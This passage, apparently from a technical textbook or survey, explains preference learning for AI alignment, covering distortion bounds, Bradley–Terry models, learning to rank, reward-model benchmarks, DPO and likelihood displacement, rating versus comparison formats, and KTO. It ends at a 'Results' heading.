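Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a training method achieves, in the worst case. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person prefers a to b with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), so a larger β means more consistent choices. With one comparison per person and many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

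(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

however many people take part. This is 1.08 for β = 1, about 2.5 for β = 5 and about 5 for β = 10.

The proof uses a population in which a small minority gives one option a utility of 1 and the rest 0. The majority gives that option 0 and all the others the same tiny utility. If the minority is the right size, every pair splits 50–50, so the data can't show which option the minority prefers. With β = 5, that option's average utility is 2.5 times that of any other.

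Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a Bradley–Terry reward model and then trains a language model to get high scores from it, can do worse than this minimum. Developers normally limit how far training can move the language model from its starting point, and under such a limit the distortion can grow exponentially with β. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, most comparisons involve an answer C that the starting model almost never writes. The reward model fits these comparisons roughly, but as a result it scores the worse of the other two answers, A and B, above the better one. The language model can in practice only choose between A and B, so it learns to give the worse one. Nash learning, the mixture method of Munos and colleagues, always achieves the minimum.

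These are worst cases, and losses with real preferences may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. For the group that fared worst, the best single mixture of coffees would have given 28% more utility than Nash learning did. A method given each person's group memberships reduced this gap to 8%. But coffee is a mild test, because few people need a particular coffee as much as a poor student needs to hear about a grant.

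### What a fit recovers from the data

The results so far start from people with utilities. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead. Each record (x, y, y′) means that answer y beat answer y′ in context x, for example in reply to a prompt. If P(x, y, y′) is the probability of that record, the data determine how often y wins when the two meet:

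ω(y over y′) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)).

Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce these probabilities if and only if there is a positive function h with

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every pair in the data. The score is then ln h. In other words, the odds must multiply along a chain, which the wine taster's odds for her three pairs did not.

Drawing the winner and the loser independently for each context, from two distributions p₊ and p₋, guarantees that the Bradley–Terry model fits. The ratio above then splits into one factor for each answer, and the score is ln(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)). Suppose a developer has a strong language model write all the winning answers and a weak one write all the losing answers. The score then measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given answer, which may be only weakly related to how much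 anyone likes it. If the developer instead makes each winning answer by editing the losing one, the two are not independent, and the Bradley–Terry model may not fit.

Conversely, if Bradley–Terry scores fit the data, some independent pair of distributions would produce the same probabilities, but the data may have come from a different process.

#### When the model is wrong

A model is misspecified if no values of its parameters satisfy the data. Pukdee and colleagues show what a Bradley–Terry fit finds in that case. Let c be the share of comparisons that fall on a pair, ω the true probability that the first option wins, and p the model's prediction. Maximum likelihood minimises the sum over all pairs of

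c · [ω ln(ω/p) + (1 − ω) ln((1 − ω)/(1 − p))].

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It equals the pair's average log-loss minus a term that doesn't depend on p, so minimising one minimises the other. The fit is therefore the closest approximation to the true probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. Errors on rarely compared pairs add little to the total loss, which is why wine C could overtake B when the taster almost never compared them.

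More data doesn't remove the error caused by fitting the wrong model. The researchers simulated two sets of preferences with the same best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, but only one set followed the model. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores were close to those best-fitting scores in both cases. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed the model and 6.6 for the set that didn't.

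#### Margin and connectivity

When the model is right, Pukdee and colleagues find that two properties determine how quickly it learns to order new pairs. One is the margin, |Δ|, which is the size of the true score gap. A fitted model orders a pair correctly whenever its error on the gap is smaller than the gap.

Connectivity, λ, measures how well the training comparisons constrain the scores that matter in the test. For any two score functions the model could learn, we can divide their mean squared disagreement about score gaps in the training comparisons by the variance of their difference over the test answers. λ is the smallest possible value of this ratio. If λ is near zero, two functions can nearly agree on the training comparisons and still disagree on the test answers. When every option has its own score, λ is equivalent to the eigenvalue λ₂ from the previous section.

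For any threshold k, the share of test pairs in the right order is, with high probability, at least

Pr(|Δ| ≥ k) − D · Comp / (k² · λ),

where D is a constant and Comp grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks with more data. In simulations, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, though high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Picking losing answers that were all very bad or all very good lowered it.

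The researchers also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests to chatbots.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

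SHP gave better results than the two datasets above it despite its smaller margins, perhaps because of its higher connectivity. But PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity, so connectivity is a rough guide at best. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of matching the test. Another reward model supplied the "correct" answers, so the accuracy figures don't measure agreement with people.

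### Ranking well with the wrong model

One defence of the Bradley–Terry model is that people often need only a ranking, which may be right even if the model's probabilities are wrong. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested the model on eight datasets, including chess, tennis, Go and Arena votes, and rejected it on all of them. Yet on six of the eight, Elo or a similar system with one score per player predicted results better than models that allow cycles, where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

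Richer models need more data because they have more parameters to estimate. Tennis players in the data had about 52 matches each, too few to estimate many parameters per player. In the card game Hearthstone, with about 4,600 games for each type of deck, the richer models predicted better. On Arena, with about 23,000 votes per language model, richer and simpler models predicted almost equally well.

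Tang and colleagues also show when the ranking itself is right. With unlimited data and every pair equally likely, Elo ranks players by their average win rate. This order is correct if strong stochastic transitivity holds, but it can be wrong if we know only that the better option wins at least half the time. In the table of three flats, for example, A beats both of the others but ranks second. If some pairs meet more often than others, the ranking can be wrong even under strong stochastic transitivity.

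The defence is reasonable for sparse data and evenly chosen pairs if the goal is to predict who wins, but it doesn't help if the goal is average utility. If 60% of customers slightly prefer flat A and 40% strongly prefer flat B, the Bradley–Terry model fits the comparisons perfectly because there are only two options. No test of fit would find a problem, but the model ranks A first even though B has the higher average utility.

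## Training models on pairs to judge unseen options

So far each option has had its own score, which we can estimate only if people have compared that option with others. When the booking site lists a new flat, nobody has compared it with anything yet. To predict what people will think of it, a program has to learn to score flats from properties they all have, such as price and distance from the sea.

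### Turning pairs into classification examples

Let φ(x) be the list of numbers that describes option x, called its feature vector. The simplest score is linear, u(x) = w · φ(x), which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The score of a is then higher than the score of b when

w · (φ(a) − φ(b)) > 0.

A linear classifier uses the same test to decide whether the vector φ(a) − φ(b) belongs to the positive class. Each comparison therefore becomes an ordinary classification example whose input is the difference between the two options' feature vectors.

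Suppose flat B costs 120 euros and is 0.5 km from the sea, while D costs 90 euros and is 2 km away. With prices in hundreds of euros, the feature vectors are (1.2, 0.5) and (0.9, 2.0). If the woman prefers B to D, the training example is the difference, (0.3, −1.5), with the label +1. Weights of −1 for price and −0.5 for distance classify it correctly, because −0.3 + 0.75 = 0.45, which is positive. The same weights give B a score of −1.45, D a score of −1.9, and a new flat at 100 euros and 1 km a score of −1.5, so the program ranks the new flat just behind B.

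The subtraction removes everything the two options have in common. The customer's age is the same for both flats, so it can affect a linear model's prediction only in combination with a property of the flat, such as age times distance. Constants cancel too, so the classifier needs no intercept. If it had one, and the winner always came first in the subtraction, it could get every training example right by always predicting +1.

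### Hinge loss and logistic loss

Finding the weights that put the fewest pairs in the wrong order is NP-hard, so programs minimise a penalty that is easier to handle, based on t, the winner's score minus the loser's. *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* lists the penalties of several well-known algorithms. The ranking SVM uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − t), and RankNet uses the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−t)).

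| Score gap t | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (wrong order) | 3 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 |

The ranking SVM minimises ½‖w‖² plus a constant C times the sum of the hinge losses. The first term keeps the weights small, and C sets how much the hinge losses count relative to that term. Once a pair's gap reaches 1, the pair has no further influence on the weights. A later section describes an experiment that trained this algorithm on clicks.

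The logistic loss never quite reaches zero. It is the negative log-likelihood of the Bradley–Terry model, so RankNet's score gaps translate into probabilities, unlike the ranking SVM's. This matters when people disagree. If 70% of people prefer a to b and the program can choose any gap, the logistic loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The hinge loss is lowest at a gap of 1, whether the majority is 51%, 70% or 99%.

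RankNet also works with nonlinear scores. Burges (2010) explains in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* that the score can come from any model whose output is differentiable in its parameters, usually a neural network. For web search, RankNet compares pages only within the same query. For each pair, the gradients on the two pages' scores are equal in size and opposite in sign, which pushes the scores apart. Summing each page's gradients before updating the network cut training time from nearly quadratic in the number of pages per query to nearly linear.

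### One classifier for each pair of labels

Label ranking means ordering a fixed set of options for each new case, such as the same few wines for each new meal. *Label Ranking by Learning Pairwise Preferences*, by Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and colleagues, trains a separate classifier for each pair of options, or m(m − 1)/2 classifiers for m options. The classifier for wines A and B takes a description of the meal and gives the probability that A is the better choice. It trains only on meals for which someone has compared A with B, so the data don't need to include every comparison for every meal.

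For a new meal, the program ranks the wines by their Borda counts, the sums of these probabilities. Suppose that, for grilled fish, wine A gets 0.8 against B and 0.6 against C, and B gets 0.7 against C. The totals are 1.4 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.7 for C.

Hüllermeier and colleagues prove that, if the probabilities are correct, ranking the wines by their totals achieves a common goal, maximising the expected Spearman rank correlation with the true ranking. A wine's expected position is then m minus its total, here 1.6, 2.1 and 2.3. Sorting by expected position minimises the expected sum of squared differences between predicted and true positions, and so maximises the expected correlation. Someone who instead wants as few pairs as possible in the wrong order can keep the same classifiers and change only how the program combines their outputs.

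Because the classifiers train separately, their probabilities can contradict each other. If 60% of people rank A above B and 90% rank B above C, then at least 50% must do both, and therefore rank A above C. In the circular example from the first section, only 40% ranked A above C, which is impossible if each person's rankings are consistent. In the researchers' experience, such contradictions are not very common.

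In their experiments, the method was faster than two alternatives that learn one score function per label, and at least competitive in accuracy. Many small training problems often take less time than one large one, because training time tends to grow faster than the number of examples. But ten labels need 45 classifiers, one for each pair, and none of them applies to an eleventh label, so new options need a score based on features.

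### Splitting the data and measuring success

A person who ranks ten flats provides 45 pairs, but they are not independent. If she misread the price of one flat, up to nine pairs could be wrong. Error bars that treat the pairs as independent will usually be too narrow, so it is safer to compute them by resampling whole people, queries or prompts.

Shared items also make it easy to accidentally test a model on items it saw in training. Suppose a dataset has four ranked answers to each of many prompts, which gives six pairs per prompt. If a developer sets aside a random 20% of the pairs for testing, both answers in about 92% of the test pairs will also appear in training pairs. The model could do well by remembering which answers tend to win, without learning anything that applies to new ones. To measure performance on unseen answers, the developer has to put all the pairs from a prompt on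 the same side of the split. If the same items recur under different prompts or users, each item also has to stay on one side.

The simplest measure of success is the share of pairs the model orders correctly. Kendall's tau is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the total, so it runs from −1 to 1. Search engines often use normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives more weight to the top of the list. A page with grade l contributes (2^l − 1) / log₂(1 + i) at position i, and NDCG divides the sum by the highest sum possible for that query.

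For example, four pages with grades 3, 2, 1 and 0 have gains of 7, 3, 1 and 0. The best order gives 7/1 + 3/1.58 + 1/2 + 0 = 9.39. Swapping the top two gives 3/1 + 7/1.58 + 1/2 + 0 = 7.92, so the NDCG is 7.92/9.39 = 0.84.

| Grades in the order shown | Pairs in the wrong order | Kendall's tau | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 2, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
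| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 6 | −1 | 0.55 |

A mistake at the top of the ranking lowers NDCG much more than one at the bottom, although Kendall's tau counts both equally. The worst possible order still scores 0.55, so an NDCG that looks high may not be good.

Because RankNet's loss counts all pairs equally, lowering it can make the top of the list worse. Burges gives an example in which moving one relevant page from first place to fourth and another up five places reduces the number of pairs in the wrong order from 13 to 11. LambdaRank, a later version, multiplies each pair's push by how much swapping the two pages would change NDCG. If the four pages above were in the best order, with equal score gaps, LambdaRank would push the top two apart about 21 times as hard as the bottom two.

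### Reward models for language models

A reward model scores answers to prompts. Developers usually start from a language model that they have already fine-tuned on example answers, and add a final layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y. The network's internal representation of the text takes the place of the feature vector, and in most designs training adjusts this representation too. If y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss is

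−ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

This is RankNet's loss, with prompts instead of search queries. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the loss, so we can't tell from the comparisons whether an answer with reward 2 to one prompt is better than an answer with reward 1 to another.

Many developers instead ask a language model to write a verdict, often after some reasoning. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network that produces a distribution of scores for each answer. The distribution can have several peaks if people judge the answer differently.

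#### How accurate they are

*RewardUQ* (2026) defines accuracy in the usual way, as the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher reward. Some newer tests are stricter. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly gives the model one correct answer and three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25%. About 70% of its prompts are real user questions that earlier tests had not used. The best model averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on spotting off-topic answers, but only 66.3% on judging whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u.

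Leading models score about 20 points lower on this test than on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs. Part of the drop may come from the format. *RM-OPD* (2026) scores the new test as three comparisons that all have to be right. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a small Qwen model scored 80.4% on the original and 55.8% on the new test. A model that gets each comparison right 80.4% of the time would get three in a row right 52% of the time if its errors were independent.

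Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest average of the reward models in a comparison that Wang and colleagues published in September 2026. It scored 82.6% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model detects subtle errors and ignores style, 73.4% on JudgeBench, which tests correctness, and 70.6% on a set of human preferences. The only closed models in the comparison were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so the results don't show how well the best current models judge answers.

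*OSReward* (2026) tests newer models, but on judging whether an AI agent has completed a computer task, so they assess one attempt at a time instead of comparing two. Claude Opus 4.8 was right 89.7% of the time, close to the roughly 90% accuracy that developers commonly want before using a judge for training.

The figure for human preferences looks low partly because people disagree. In the Anthropic dataset of helpful and harmless answers, two judges agree only about 63% of the time. At that rate, even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a randomly chosen judge on at most about 75% of pairs. In another dataset, MultiPref, judges took opposite sides on 45.6% of pairs.

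Scoring rules can also change how models rank. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tests reward models for video. One of them, VisionReward, produced no preference on 21% of pairs. It ranked second when the benchmark excluded those pairs and seventh when they counted as errors.

#### Whether accuracy predicts usefulness

One way to use a reward model is to generate several answers and keep the one it scores highest. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers per prompt. A model's accuracy on their benchmark correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers it selected.

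Accuracy was a much weaker guide in one experiment that used 17 reward models to train a language model. Reward models with scores from 49.8% to 68.5% gave similarly good results. But results were much worse when the reward model and the language model started from different fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, even if the reward model had a high score. A developer therefore can't choose a reward model by its leaderboard rank alone. An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the top models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training.

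*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) shows how much such conclusions depend on the measure. It compared its ranking of reward models with how well they selected answers. The NDCG was 0.92, but the Spearman correlation was only 0.26. NDCG can be high even when the order is bad, so the low correlation is a useful warning.

### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF trains a language model on a reward model's scores, using a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In the paper's tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO. Those tests didn't settle which method is better, and in 2025 Malik and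 colleagues' best PPO run beat a comparable model trained with DPO.

#### The derivation

For one prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y, and π₀(y) the probability before training. The goal of RLHF is to maximise

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sums run over all possible answers. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and β sets how much it counts.

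Now define a new policy π\* by multiplying each starting probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · ln Z.

If we substitute this for r(y) in the goal, the terms with π₀ cancel and what remains is

β · ln Z − β · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π\*(y)).

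The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is the divergence between π and π\*, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π\*.

We can't compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. We can then replace π\* with the model in training, π, and put the difference into the usual loss:

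−ln σ(β · [ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]).

The language model acts as its own reward model. An answer's implied reward is β times the log of the factor by which its probability has changed since training began.

Each gradient step pushes ln π(y⁺) up and ln π(y⁻) down. The size of the push is β times the probability, under the model's implied rewards, that y⁻ would be preferred to y⁺. Pairs that these rewards rank in the wrong order therefore have the most effect, as with Elo ratings. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

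#### Comparison with training on one good answer

Supervised fine-tuning needs only a good answer, and minimises −ln π(y⁺). It can lower this loss only by making that answer more likely. The DPO loss depends on the ratio between two answers' probabilities, as this example with β = 0.1 shows:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Fine-tuning loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
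| Before training | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Outcome 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Outcome 2 | 20% | 2% | 78% | 1.61 | 0.58 |

In both outcomes the preferred answer has become ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the DPO loss is the same. But in outcome 2 the preferred answer is half as likely as before, and the model usually writes something that nobody has judged.

The cause is missing comparisons. If the data connected all possible answers, the ratios between their probabilities would determine every probability, because probabilities add up to 1. A typical dataset has only two of the enormous number of answers the model could write for each prompt.

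#### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

This happens in practice, and *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it likelihood displacement. They trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, on average over ten runs with different prompts. Much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes". But when they trained a smaller model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely.

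In their explanation, a language model has a vector for each word, and a word is more likely when its vector points in the same direction as the model's internal state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the one for "Never". If the two words are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may favour an unrelated or opposite word.

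In an invented example, each answer has two coordinates, agreement and emphasis. "No" is (−3, 0), "Never" is (−4, 2) and "Yes" is (3, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, −2), which points slightly toward agreement. Suppose the model starts with probabilities of 85% for "No", 10% for "Never" and 5% for "Yes". Adding (1, −2) to its internal state makes "No" far more likely than "Never", as intended, but it also raises "Yes" to 96% and lowers "No" to 4%.

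*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that a single DPO step on an isolated pair raises the probability of the preferred answer, and suggests that the fall in that probability may come from related answers in larger datasets. Larger datasets can make the fall worse, but Razin and colleagues show that one pair is enough to cause it. The two findings are compatible because the probability can rise at first and fall later. In the invented example, the first small steps make "No" slightly more likely, because "Never" at first loses probability faster than "Yes" gains it.

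They also found a case where it matters for safety. They had two chat models write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then trained the models with DPO to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of prompts, both answers were already refusals, so the two answers in most pairs were very similar. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

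The fall in the likelihood of preferred answers is probably harmless in many cases of general instruction following, where DPO often improves results. However, *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred answers became much less likely in the test data too, not just in the training data.

#### Remedies

One remedy is to add the fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer to the DPO loss, which penalises outcome 2 directly. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop in refusals.

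Removing pairs with similar answers worked better. Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the model's internal representations of the two answers. On a general dataset, this measure correctly predicted which groups of pairs would make preferred answers less likely, while counting the edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised refusal rates more than adding the fine-tuning loss did. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that refusals fell again. Since this discards at least 85% of the data, it may be less wasteful to collect pairs with more distinct answers from the start. When the researchers used answers written by a variety of models and labeled by people, the preferred answers became more likely and refusals didn't drop.

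Another approach changes the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found that 99.63% of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first pass through the data kept losing probability in each of the next three. The paper's proposed loss, SquaredPO, raises the effective β for a preferred answer as its probability falls, which pulls the answer back toward its starting probability.

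## Ratings, rankings, votes and response times, and which questions to ask

The training methods described so far mostly use pairwise comparisons, but a developer can also ask people for ratings, full rankings or a single thumbs up or down. These formats differ in how much information an answer provides, how much effort it takes, and how likely the person is to answer differently next time.

### What one answer can tell

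Information theory measures the information in an answer in bits. A yes-or-no comparison carries at most one bit, when both answers are equally likely, and less when one is more predictable. If the booking site already estimates a 90% chance that the woman prefers B to D, her answer carries 0.47 bits on average. A full ranking of four flats has 24 possible outcomes, so it can carry up to log₂ 24, or about 4.58 bits. Since each comparison carries at most one bit, no method can guarantee finding the ranking with fewer than five comparisons.

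| Question | Possible answers | Bits, at most | Orders left out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down for one flat | 2 | 1 | 24 |
| One to five stars for one flat | 5 | 2.32 | 24 |
| Which of two flats is better? | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Which of the four is best? | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Which of the four are best and worst? | 12 | 3.58 | 2 |
| Full ranking of the four | 24 | 4.58 | 1 |

Choosing the best and worst of four flats is efficient because it settles five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two. A thumb or a star rating can show whether a flat is any good, which a ranking can't, because the woman could rank four flats she hates as easily as four she loves.

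Errors quickly reduce these amounts. If only 80% of her choices between flats match her actual preference, a comparison gives at most 0.28 bits of information about that preference.

Longer rankings take more effort. For this reason, projects often ask people to mark only the best or worst few answers, according to the survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026). Ratings take less effort per item, but different people use the scale differently, and some avoid its ends.

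Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that language model developers most commonly ask for a comparison with degrees, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". An even number of steps rules out ties. In its early work, Anthropic used eight steps but trained the reward model only on which answer won. Chat apps often ask users for only a thumbs up or down on one answer.

Ignoring how strongly judges prefer one answer to another may not lose much information. The 2026 survey analysed HelpSteer3, Nvidia's collection of human judgments on chatbot answers, and found that knowing which answer each judge chose was mostly enough to recover the judges' combined preference. Scores and written comments added little, partly because the analysis was trying to recover a preference between two answers. Comments are more useful for finding out what is wrong with an answer.

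### When comparing beats scoring

Anyone can turn two ratings into a comparison by checking which is higher. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether this makes ratings at least as good as comparisons. They ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, with 100 workers in each. Some workers gave a number for each item, and others said which of two items had the higher number. The researchers then converted the first group's numbers into comparisons.

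| Task | Error, comparing | Error, rating | Time, comparing | Time, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
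| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors than rating on every task, probably because people don't compare two distances by estimating each one and subtracting. However, the advantage was small for taglines and search results, the two tasks most like stating a preference. Those tasks have no right answer, so their "error" is how often workers disagreed with each other. The times are for whole tasks, and comparing two items takes one answer while rating both takes two, so the difference in time per answer may be smaller.

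Fewer errors per answer don't settle the matter, because each comparison also contains less information. Suppose we spread n judgments evenly over d items, and the noise has variance σ_r² for ratings and σ_c² for comparisons. With ratings, the best achievable average squared error per item, in the worst case, is

d · σ_r² / n.

For comparisons under Thurstone's model, Shah and colleagues prove that it lies between

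0.0008κ · d · σ_c² / n and (5/κ²) · d · σ_c² / n.

Here κ is p(1 − p) for the most lopsided pair that the range of scores allows, where p is the probability that the better item wins. All these expressions contain d/n, so which format is better depends on the noise and the range of scores, not on the number of items or judgments. Shah and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their 2015 paper. But κ is at most 0.25, so the two bounds differ by a factor of at least 400,000, and a developer can rarely use the theorem to choose a format. The researchers recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers.

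They also estimated scores from the answers of five randomly chosen workers per format, and repeated this 100 times. Ratings had a lower squared error only in the spelling task, where the two formats were practically tied, at 0.350 for ratings and 0.358 for comparisons. For distances, the error was 0.330 with ratings and 0.168 with comparisons. Comparisons also ranked the items better in all three tasks they tested, including spelling.

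For chatbot answers, ratings and comparisons are closer. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had people rate two answers on a five-point scale and then compare them. When both answers had the same helpfulness rating, people still had a consistent favourite in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons picked up differences that the ratings missed.

The researchers then trained reward models on each format and tested them on the original RewardBench. Training on helpfulness ratings gave an accuracy of 93.0%, and training on plain comparisons gave 91.5%. Multiplying each comparison's loss by how strongly people preferred the winner raised the accuracy from comparisons to 92.7%. Training on ratings first, then on these weighted comparisons, gave 93.7%. Collecting both is reasonable if the budget allows, although the gains are small. The comparisons may have benefited from the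 ratings, since people rated both answers just before comparing them.

In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), direct ratings and pairwise comparisons also gave similar rankings. On one dataset, experts' direct ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with Bradley–Terry scores fitted to human comparisons.

### How far raters agree

People often change their preference when they judge the same pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance.

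This limits reward models just as disagreement between judges does. Someone who picks her usual favourite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, repeats her choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Even a perfect model of these ten people could therefore predict only about 80% of their choices.

Agreement between people depends heavily on the task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two raters judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56.0% of the time, little better than chance. Other studies measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 among three raters who compared 400 pairs of replies in dementia-care conversations.

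Some published agreement figures are much higher because the researchers removed disagreements first. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.89, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Three to five people rated each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. The researchers kept the three ratings closest to each other, and discarded the pair if even these differed by more than two points.

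This filter is weak when there are five judgments. At least three will always favour the same answer, and judgments on the same side differ by at most two points. The pair would therefore pass even if everyone had answered at random, and the judgments it kept would look fairly consistent.

Filtering greatly increased agreement between annotators in the earlier HelpSteer2 data. Wang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.489 for the raw comparisons and 0.878 after filtering and removing pairs with no clear favourite. For helpfulness ratings, *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports 0.465 before quality checks and 0.706 after. Before any cleaning, people agreed about equally well on comparisons and ratings.

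### Learning from single good or bad labels

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, so it can't use a thumbs up on a single answer. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which can. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

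As with DPO, let r be the logarithm of the factor by which an answer's probability has changed since training began. The reference point z is the average of r over the answers that the model now writes. The loss for one example is

good answer: λ₁ · [1 − σ(β(r − z))]
bad answer: λ₂ · [1 − σ(β(z − r))].

Training therefore raises r above z for good answers and lowers it below z for bad ones. Suppose β = 0.1, λ₁ = 1, and a good answer has become ten times as likely, so r = 2.3. If z is 0, the loss has fallen from 0.50 to 0.44. If z has also risen to 2.3, the loss is still 0.50, so moving the model away from its starting point indiscriminately does not reduce the loss.

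Calculating z exactly would be slow, so the researchers match each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, average r over these mismatched pairs, and use zero if the average is negative.

#### What KTO assumes

In a pair, the rejected answer is the reference point, so anything that affects both answers equally, such as a strict judge or a difficult prompt, cancels out. KTO has no second answer, so it relies on "good" meaning roughly the same thing for every judge and prompt. Suppose one user gives a thumbs up to anything usable and another only to excellent answers. They might agree on every pair but give opposite ratings to an answer that is usable but not excellent.

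The developer also has to choose the weights λ₁ for good examples and λ₂ for bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the good examples 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. If there are ten bad examples for every good one, λ₁ should then be 10 to 15 times λ₂.

DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, while KTO gives the most weight to examples where r is close to z and very little to those where r is far above or below it. This protects the model from mistaken labels, but it can keep the model from learning correct labels that are hard to fit. The researchers therefore expect DPO to work better than KTO when comparisons are consistent and have little noise.

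#### Results

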